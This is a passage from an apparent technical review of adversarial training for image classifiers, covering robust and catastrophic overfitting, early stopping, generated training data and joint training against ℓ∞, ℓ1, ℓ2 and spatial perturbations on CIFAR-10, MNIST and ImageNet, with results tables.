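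Robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose for most of the remaining training and ended at 51.4%, while robust error on the training images kept falling. This overfitting did not show up in clean test error, which was slightly lower at the end of training (13.4%) than when robust test error was lowest (13.9%).

In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so models are often trained for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues found that this worked badly for adversarial training on all four datasets they tried. One of these, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers. The final errors in the table are averages over the last five epochs.

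| Dataset and training attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Change in clean test error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | −0.2 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | +2.4 |
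| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | +13.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | +23.1 |

The ImageNet rows show the largest rises in error but are the least precise. Rice and colleagues continued training published networks instead of starting from scratch, and the curves were very noisy. The final ℓ∞ error had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points over the last five epochs. Measuring the rise from the lowest point of a noisy curve exaggerates it, but the ℓ∞ error still rose by about 19 points from the published network's starting value of 66.4%. The paper gives three different values for the ImageNet ℓ2 budget (76/255, 128/255 and 3).

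On CIFAR-10, robust test error began rising just after the learning rate dropped. The drop isn't necessary for overfitting, since on SVHN the error started rising before the first drop. Smoother learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10 gave smoother error curves, but these still turned upwards, and their lowest errors were higher than with the sudden drop. Wider networks were more robust overall, but at every width the final network was less robust than the best checkpoint from the same run.

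### Early stopping and the remedies that failed to beat it

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this and used a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The weights they kept had a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the epoch by its test error would have given 46.7%, so very little of the gain from early stopping comes from using the test set to choose the epoch.

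Early stopping also brought plain PGD training about level with TRADES, a leading method at the time. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ. Its published robust error was 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement on plain PGD training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 42.3%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES until it converged, its robust error rose to 50.6%, so most of its apparent advantage had come from stopping sooner. The two methods are also close under AutoAttack, with RobustBench listing 53.4% robust accuracy for early-stopped PGD and 53.1% for TRADES, although the PGD network is larger.

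Rice and colleagues then tried standard ways to prevent overfitting in the ResNet-18, tuning each one. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. For the last row, they added about 500,000 photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 46.7% | 46.9% |
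| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra photographs | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of these methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties were either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the network didn't learn enough. Combining early stopping with the extra photographs was the only clear improvement. Without early stopping, the error of the network trained on extra photographs varied so much from epoch to epoch that its average was no better.

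### Proposed explanations

The benefit of extra photographs suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that it can need much more even for simple artificial data. A shortage of data mainly explains why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images, but it doesn't explain why test accuracy falls during training instead of levelling off. Other explanations concern what the network learns in the later epochs.

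One possible cause of overfitting is that the labels don't match the attacked images. A training label gives all the probability to one class, even if the attack has made the image look partly like another. The network can then fit the label only by memorising the image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within the usual ℓ∞ budget can produce images that people also misclassify, and preliminary tests suggested that attacks during training also produce such images.

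Softer labels also help. In knowledge distillation, a network learns from the probabilities that another network gives to every class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier result in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. This fits the label explanation, but softer labels would help under other explanations too.

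If a slight change to the weights raises the loss sharply, the network may be fitting its training images too exactly. Adversarial weight perturbation is meant to prevent this. It shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before computing each update, which steers training towards weights around which the loss changes less. On RobustBench, a Wide ResNet trained this way has 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for TRADES on the same architecture. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.1% for weight perturbation on a ResNet-18, with 81.1% clean accuracy.

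Weight perturbation seems to add less when there is more data. Among RobustBench entries that used extra images on another Wide ResNet, one with weight perturbation reached 60.0% robust accuracy, compared with 59.5% for an earlier one without it. These entries also differ in other training details, but flatter loss surfaces and more data may partly solve the same problem. A gain from flatness doesn't show that sharpness causes the overfitting, since memorising images could itself make the loss surface sharp.

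Wei and colleagues propose that the network gives up useful features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish a car from a bird under attack, but they also raise the network's score for "truck". If the label is simply "car", any probability given to "truck" adds to the loss. Early in training, the network can still reduce its loss by learning about wheels. Later, it can reduce the loss on its training images further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. It then has less evidence for classifying new images under attack.

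To test this, they calculated how much each of the network's final features contributed to the score for the correct class on attacked test images. Averaging these contributions within each class i gives a vector Aᵢ. Their measure of shared features adds up the positive similarities between different classes:

CAS = Σ over i ≠ j of max( cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), 0 )

In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the measured use of shared features rose until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy peaked, and had fallen substantially by the end. With knowledge distillation, there was less robust overfitting, and the final network used shared features about as much as the most robust one. The pattern also appeared with other datasets, architectures and norms. It is a correlation, however, and memorisation could reduce both robustness and the use of shared features.

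Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this overfitting to training images that a network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined every network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images. The 60 Wide ResNets, which are much larger, all misclassified the same 1,559. Many of the images are therefore hard only for smaller networks.

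Lee and Chung's theory uses artificial images made of patches, in which one patch carries a feature that reveals the class and the others contain random noise. The network can't represent this feature in the hard images, so it can reduce its loss on them only by memorising their noise. They prove that when a two-layer network learns from a teacher that is confident about the hard images, the memorised noise eventually overpowers the useful signal. If the teacher is uncertain about those images, memorising their noise reduces the loss much less.

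They also ran experiments with different teachers. A student overfitted less when its teacher came from the most robust epoch of an earlier run, and more when the teacher came from the last epoch. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the teacher themselves. But the theory assumes that the network can never learn the feature in the hard images, and that training attacks alter only the patch with the feature. Fewer images are hard for larger networks, yet Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every width they tested, so extra capacity alone doesn't prevent it.

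These explanations are compatible. A network trained on too few images may lower its remaining training loss by memorising noise and discarding shared features, and end up in a sharp region of the loss surface. The experiments do not show how much each process contributes.

### Generated images and the CIFAR-10 record

The largest improvements since 2020 have come from training on many more images, most of them produced by generative models. The table gives RobustBench results for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The two numbers after "WRN" are the depth and the width factor of the Wide ResNet.

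| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD with early stopping | WRN-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Weight perturbation | WRN-34-10 | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Improved data augmentation | WRN-34-10 | 88.7% | 57.8% |
| 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
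| 50 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated images | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Image quality matters as well as quantity. A WRN-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an older generator reached 63.4%, four points lower than the one trained with 20 million from a newer generator. Newer augmentation methods also help more than the cutout and mixup that Rice and colleagues tried.

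*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that more data can prevent robust overfitting. They trained a vision transformer with different proportions of real and generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% using only the CIFAR-10 training set and 73.8% with 90% generated images.

They also trained without early stopping and tested the last saved network each time. Training a larger transformer for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.2% to 75.0%. Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and their networks became less robust within 200 epochs. The two studies differ in architecture and training settings, but long training can evidently keep improving robustness when there are enough varied images.

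As of late 2026, that 75.0% (74.97% before rounding) appears to be the highest accuracy under AutoAttack for a network that relies on adversarial training alone. RobustBench did not list it in April 2026. Its top entry then was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%.

*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after adversarial training by replacing internal values close to their average with that average. This raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* still lists that figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But replacing a range of values with a constant removes the gradient in that range. An attack that substitutes a usable gradient lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

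Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. The network starts each classification from a random internal state, so they used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. They caution that the result is not directly comparable with those on the standard leaderboard. They also ran gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking, but randomised defences have often looked stronger than they were.

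Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far scaling could go. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas for the test loss L. With perfectly realistic generated images, one formula reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become, and it corresponds to an AutoAttack accuracy of about 90%.

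They estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, and the fit used only Wide ResNets. Wu and colleagues have since done better with a different architecture. The projection therefore supports the claim that simply enlarging current methods is inefficient more strongly than the claim that no method can exceed 90%.

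Some of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unclear or produced a convincing picture of another class. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The sample of people was tiny, but the result suggests that even the usual ℓ∞ budget sometimes changes an image's true label.

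Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* compared 96 CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast adversarial training saves time by using a single-step attack, usually FGSM, instead of PGD. Mądry and colleagues had already seen FGSM-trained networks fail against PGD at the same perturbation budget. The failure can also come suddenly after many successful epochs. In this case, called catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero while accuracy against the training attack stays high.

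Robust overfitting appears on new images under the attack used in training, whereas catastrophic overfitting can appear even on the training images under a stronger attack. Rice and colleagues saw both with FGSM training. A step size of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented that, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. More frequent measurements showed that the main drop took only about 75 batches.

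In one run, over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero. FGSM had become almost harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. This is a case of gradient masking, and it shows that even a weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse.

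Pan attributes the failure to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the failure. Moving in a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Minimizing the training loss therefore did almost nothing to move the weights back.

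The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops too far. Pan tested this with a more elaborate single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.5%. The fix doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

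*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links catastrophic overfitting to gradients that become concentrated in a small part of the image. Training with its modified single-step attack, random noise and a penalty on changes in the output reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1.42 times as long as plain FGSM training. When an ordinary FGSM step replaced the modified attack, training collapsed on one of three random seeds.

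*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. On this view, the network overfits to the pattern that the single-step attack leaves in the image. The deepfake detectors that resisted FGSM but not PGD may have overfitted in a similar way.

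Many fixes make the training attack less predictable or more accurate. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that add random noise or adapt the step size. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) also describes penalties that keep the gradients for clean and perturbed images aligned. Checking each training run with a strong multi-step attack is still essential, because these methods can collapse on some runs.

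### Accuracy on unseen perturbation types

Robust overfitting lowers accuracy on the perturbation type used in training, but it doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on other types. Rice and colleagues tracked only clean error and error under the training type, so their results don't show whether accuracy on other types also falls.

In the CIFAR-10 run, an attacker who could use every change allowed in training and some others could fool the most robust network on at least 43.2% of test images and the final network on at least 51.4%. Although this minimum rises, the actual error could be much higher for both networks and might not rise between them. The error under ℓ∞ attack sets no minimum for an attacker who can only warp or recolour images.

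The proposed explanations suggest that overfitting would also cause some loss of robustness to perturbation types not used in training. If memorised noise overpowers the signal that makes a network robust, as Lee and Chung theorise, other attacks that weaken the signal should also become more effective. On ImageNet, clean error rose so much that accuracy on most other perturbation types probably fell too. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy improved slightly, which could offset some of the loss under mild attacks.

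Kang and colleagues saw protection against held-out attacks decline at large ℓ∞ budgets. Robust overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason, because it should also have lowered their networks' robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on test images, and that robustness mostly rose.

A direct test would be to save copies of the network throughout a single training run and attack each copy with warps, recolouring and JPEG-space changes, as well as the perturbation type used in training. If accuracy peaks at different epochs for different types, the usual form of early stopping would select a network less robust to unseen attacks than another from the same run.

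## Training against several perturbation types at once

A developer who knows of several attacks can train a classifier against all of them. Testing it on the perturbation types used in training shows whether one network can be robust to several types at once, and testing it on other types shows whether that robustness transfers. Joint training might improve transfer because a shortcut that works against one type often fails against another.

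Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different perturbation type, may be robust to neither type.

### Three ways to combine attacks

Suppose the trainer wants robustness to n perturbation types with allowed sets S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives. "Max" training runs an attack of every type on each image and trains only on the result with the highest loss:

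min over θ of E [ max over i of max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

"Avg" training runs the same attacks and trains on all the results:

min over θ of E [ (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Max training targets union accuracy, and avg training targets average accuracy. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) added an option that takes less computation because it picks one perturbation type at random for each batch and runs only that attack.

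Say an image has a loss of 0.2 under an ℓ∞ attack, 0.3 under ℓ2 and 2.5 under ℓ1. Max training uses only the ℓ1 version. Avg training uses all three, for a mean loss of 1.0. Random training uses the ℓ1 version about a third of the time.

With three perturbation types, max and avg training take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and their training time grows in proportion to the number of types. Random training takes the same amount of time however many types there are.

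All three recipes need a fast attack for every perturbation type. For ℓ1, the standard PGD step changes only one of an image's 3,072 values, which makes the attack very slow. Tramèr and Boneh wrote a version that changes more values in each step. They chose the share at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack, because with a fixed share the network overfitted and was not robust in general.

### Two types on CIFAR-10

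Tramèr and Boneh trained the wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. They tested each network on 1,000 images.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
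| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If joint training did not reduce robustness, one network could match the specialists' accuracies of 71.0% under ℓ∞ attack and 66.2% under ℓ1 attack. Its union accuracy could then be as high as 66.2%, if every image it got wrong under ℓ∞ attack was also one it got wrong under ℓ1 attack. Max training fell five points short of this maximum but beat the best specialist's union accuracy by eight points, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

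The max network's union accuracy is only 1.4 points below its ℓ1 accuracy, so most images that resist one type also resist the other. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both perturbation types.

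A second experiment paired the ℓ∞ attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Union accuracy was 8.7% after ℓ∞ training and 65.7% after max training, against a ceiling of 71.0%.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Joint training on three norms did worse on MNIST, even though it should be an easier dataset. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2, and counted an image as robust only if both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks failed on it.

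| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Avg | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The specialists imply a ceiling of 71.8%, almost 20 points above the best joint network. The cause lies partly in the network's first layer. After ℓ∞ training, a few of its filters act as thresholds of the form

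ReLU( a · (x − 0.3) )

where x is the brightness of one pixel and a is a positive constant. The filter outputs zero until the pixel's brightness passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are background with a brightness of 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise them to 0.3 at most, so the filter stays off and the attack has no effect on it. This is real robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can activate the filters by raising a few pixels well past 0.3. But a filter's output is constant below 0.3, so its gradient there is zero and gives PGD no information about which pixels to raise. A gradient-free attack finds these pixels by trying large changes directly. On the ℓ∞-trained network, accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 78.1% with PGD and 14.0% with the gradient-free Boundary Attack.

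Thresholds can therefore lower the training loss without adding robustness. The ℓ∞-trained network scored higher under ℓ2 PGD (78.1%) than the network trained on ℓ2 PGD (74.7%), although its true ℓ2 accuracy was about 60 points lower. The ℓ2-trained network had found a worse solution to its own training problem, but a much more robust one. Including ℓ∞ attacks in training encourages the network to learn thresholds, which then keep the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in the same training run from revealing its weakness to those perturbation types. The max network scored 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

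A network can fail even on a perturbation type included in its training if it can easily defeat the training attack for that type without becoming robust. Thresholds resemble the pixel-rounding shortcut that Schott and colleagues demonstrated on MNIST, but a network has much less opportunity to use them on photographs.

### Attacks that mix perturbation types

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one perturbation type for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two types, using up to a fraction β of the maximum perturbation allowed for one and 1 − β of the maximum for the other. With β at one half, for example, the attacker may rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and then add ℓ∞ noise of up to 2/255.

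| Max-trained network | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

An attacker gains little by mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, which matches the theory for linear classifiers. The effects of pixel changes on a linear classifier's score add up, so if one change lowers the score by 4 and another lowers it by 6, combining half of each lowers it by 5, which is less than the second change achieves alone. Networks are close to linear near each image, so the same should roughly hold for them.

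Rotations and shifts move pixels rather than adding to their values, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that combining them with ℓ∞ noise can be more effective than either attack alone, even on a linear classifier. A likely reason is that a small rotation or shift does much of the damage of a large one, so the attacker can use the rest of the perturbation budget for noise.

The mixed attacker fits Dai and colleagues' strict definition of an unforeseen attack, because it can make every change used in training and some others. Training on both perturbation types did not protect the network from their combination.

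### Stronger and cheaper training

Max training runs each attack separately, so the ℓ∞ attack never makes use of changes that only the ℓ1 budget allows. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
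2. Form one candidate step per norm: the gradient's sign for ℓ∞, the gradient scaled to a fixed length for ℓ2, and a change to a few of the most influential values for ℓ1.
3. Project each candidate back into the allowed set for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and start the next step from it.

MSD can switch norms between steps, but every image it produces lies inside at least one of the three sets. It therefore searches the union of those sets better, and does not train the network on mixtures that fall outside it.

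Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reported union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg training and 34.9% for max training. The low figure for max training is surprising because it has the same worst-case objective as MSD. They found that its results depended heavily on settings such as step sizes. On MNIST, max training exceeded 40% union accuracy with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs.

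Croce and Hein (2021) later repeated the comparison in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* and found no such gap. They trained the same architecture from scratch with every method, using the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The times per epoch in the table come from their fine-tuning runs on the same architecture.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
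|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | – |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | – |
| Random | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
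| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Max and MSD perform equally well here, so MSD's main advantages are that it needs less computation and is easier to tune. All five joint methods beat the best specialist by at least 18 points, and max training came within about four points of the 48.1% ceiling that the specialists' results imply. Random training matched avg training with a third of the computation.

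Maini and colleagues tested MSD on CIFAR-10 with the perturbation budgets Tramèr and Boneh had used and a similar wide ResNet. MSD reached 63.2% union accuracy, compared with 61.1% for Tramèr and Boneh's max training. However, Maini and colleagues took the 61.1% figure from the earlier paper and had to reconstruct its attacks.

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), trains only against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. It omits ℓ2 because, by their earlier theorem, a linear classifier that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes at the usual budgets also resists ℓ2 changes at the usual budget. For each batch, E-AT runs one of the two attacks, more often the one that currently causes more errors. If the network gets 60% of images wrong under ℓ1 attack and 40% wrong under ℓ∞, E-AT uses ℓ1 with probability 0.6.

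Croce and Hein tested the theorem's prediction on a ResNet-18 by raising one of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets and lowering the other so that the predicted ℓ2 radius stayed the same. Measured ℓ2 robustness also stayed nearly the same, even though the weaker guarantee, which holds for any classifier, ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. When Maini and colleagues dropped ℓ2 from MSD on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only two percentage points. Training for robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can therefore also provide robustness to an intermediate norm left out of training.

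Madaan and colleagues added a learned noise generator to random training. The generator is a small network that takes an image and some random numbers and returns noise within the attack's budget. For each batch, the program first makes a trial update of the classifier on the noisy images. It then adjusts the generator to lower the trial classifier's loss on attacked images. Finally, it updates the real classifier on the attacked images, with a penalty if its predictions for the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image disagree. The noise need not resemble any attack, because it only has to be useful for training. Madaan and colleagues report better robustness than earlier joint methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, with little more computation than random training.

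Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, address the conflict between robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Their method trains on the worse of the two attacks and adds a penalty on images that the network already classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack. The penalty grows as the network's predictions under the two attacks diverge, which discourages trading one kind of robustness for the other. To protect clean accuracy, the method also compares the updates from an epoch of ordinary training and an epoch of adversarial training, layer by layer, and adds the useful part of the ordinary update to the adversarial one.

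A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP had 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy at the usual budgets, compared with 44.0% and 80.4% for max training in the table above. These figures may understate RAMP's small improvement, because Jiang and Singh tested it with the full AutoAttack and Croce and Hein used only the two PGD-based parts. RAMP's highest published union accuracy, 53.3%, comes from fine-tuning an existing robust network.

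Certified training for several norms remains far behind adversarial training. Croce and Hein describe their 2019 certified method as limited to small networks and small perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh expect that certifying robustness to several perturbation types would widen the gap between provable and measured robustness.

### Types outside the training mix

Croce and Hein also tested larger networks (WRN-28-10) on eight attacks that none of them had trained on. Three of the attacks change only a limited number of pixels, a patch, or a frame around the edge of the image. The other five are the optimised fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping and JPEG attacks of Kang and colleagues. The last column gives accuracy on the random distortions of CIFAR-10-C.

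| Training | Mean over eight attacks | Union of eight attacks | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 0% | 71.6% |
| ℓ∞ only | 30.5% | 2.0% | 72.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 29.6% | 4.5% | 79.2% |
| ℓ1 only | 34.9% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Avg | 38.0% | 10.9% | 73.6% |
| Random | 38.9% | 13.8% | 72.0% |
| MSD | 38.7% | 12.9% | 71.7% |
| Max | 39.7% | 15.3% | 71.3% |
| E-AT | 40.4% | 15.9% | 71.3% |

Joint training improved transfer to unseen attacks. Mean accuracy was only 5.5 points higher than that of the network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations, but union accuracy nearly doubled. An attacker who could choose among the eight types would still fool the best network on 84% of images.

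Most of the gain seems to come from combining the specialists' strengths. The ℓ1 specialist was the best of the three against the limited-pixel and patch attacks, and the ℓ∞ specialist was the best against frames, snow, Gabor noise and warping. Taking the best specialist for each attack gives a mean accuracy of 40.8%, almost the same as the single E-AT network's 40.4%. JPEG attacks are the clearest exception, since E-AT scored 38.7% on them and no specialist scored above 25.5%. Against fog, E-AT's accuracy was 34.8%, lower than the 47.3% of the network without adversarial training.

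This may explain why adding ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training barely changed the held-out score in the earlier experiment by Kang and colleagues. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training protect against many of the same changes, while ℓ1 training adds resistance to changes in a few pixels or a patch. Two of the eight attacks here make such changes, which also gives networks trained on ℓ1 an advantage.

Joint training shows no such benefit on random distortions. All five joint methods scored below both the ℓ1-only and ℓ2-only models on CIFAR-10-C. Maini and colleagues found a similar result with a smaller network, which scored 74.2% after MSD training and 82.7% after ℓ2 training alone. Jiang and Singh report that RAMP scored 75.5% on these distortions and had 26.1% union accuracy on unseen attacks. The 26.1% is not comparable with the 15.9% for E-AT because the attacks differ.

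### Adding an attack after training

New attacks often appear after a developer has finished training, and retraining a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute. Croce and Hein trained a very large ℓ∞-trained network (WRN-70-16) for three more epochs on CIFAR-10, either on one new norm or with E-AT.

| Further training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| ℓ2 only | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
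| ℓ1 only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |

The network learned the new perturbation type very quickly but lost much of its old robustness. Three epochs of ℓ1 training cut its ℓ∞ accuracy by 32 points, nearly halving it. E-AT, which kept the old attack in training, lost 11 points and reached a union accuracy of 51.2%. After training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone, union accuracy was at most 34%.

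Jiang and Singh found that a single epoch of ℓ1 training substantially lowered an ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, even on the training images. E-AT also lowered this accuracy a lot in its first epoch, and RAMP lowered it less.

Networks that are already robust to one perturbation type learn robustness to another more easily, even if they start with almost no accuracy against it. Three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning raised the WRN-70-16's accuracy under ℓ1 attack from 8.1% to 70.2%. Croce and Hein report that the same fine-tuning did not produce competitive robustness in a network without previous adversarial training. An ℓ∞-trained network may therefore have learned features that help against ℓ1 attacks, even though it does not use them effectively before fine-tuning.

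E-AT also works at a larger scale. One epoch on ImageNet raised a small vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 36.4%.

Retraining on every old attack takes more computation as the list grows. The output penalty of Dai and colleagues (2025) raised union accuracy over a sequence of updates as new attacks were added, but a developer still needs to retest the old types after each update.

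### Pixel, colour and warping attacks together

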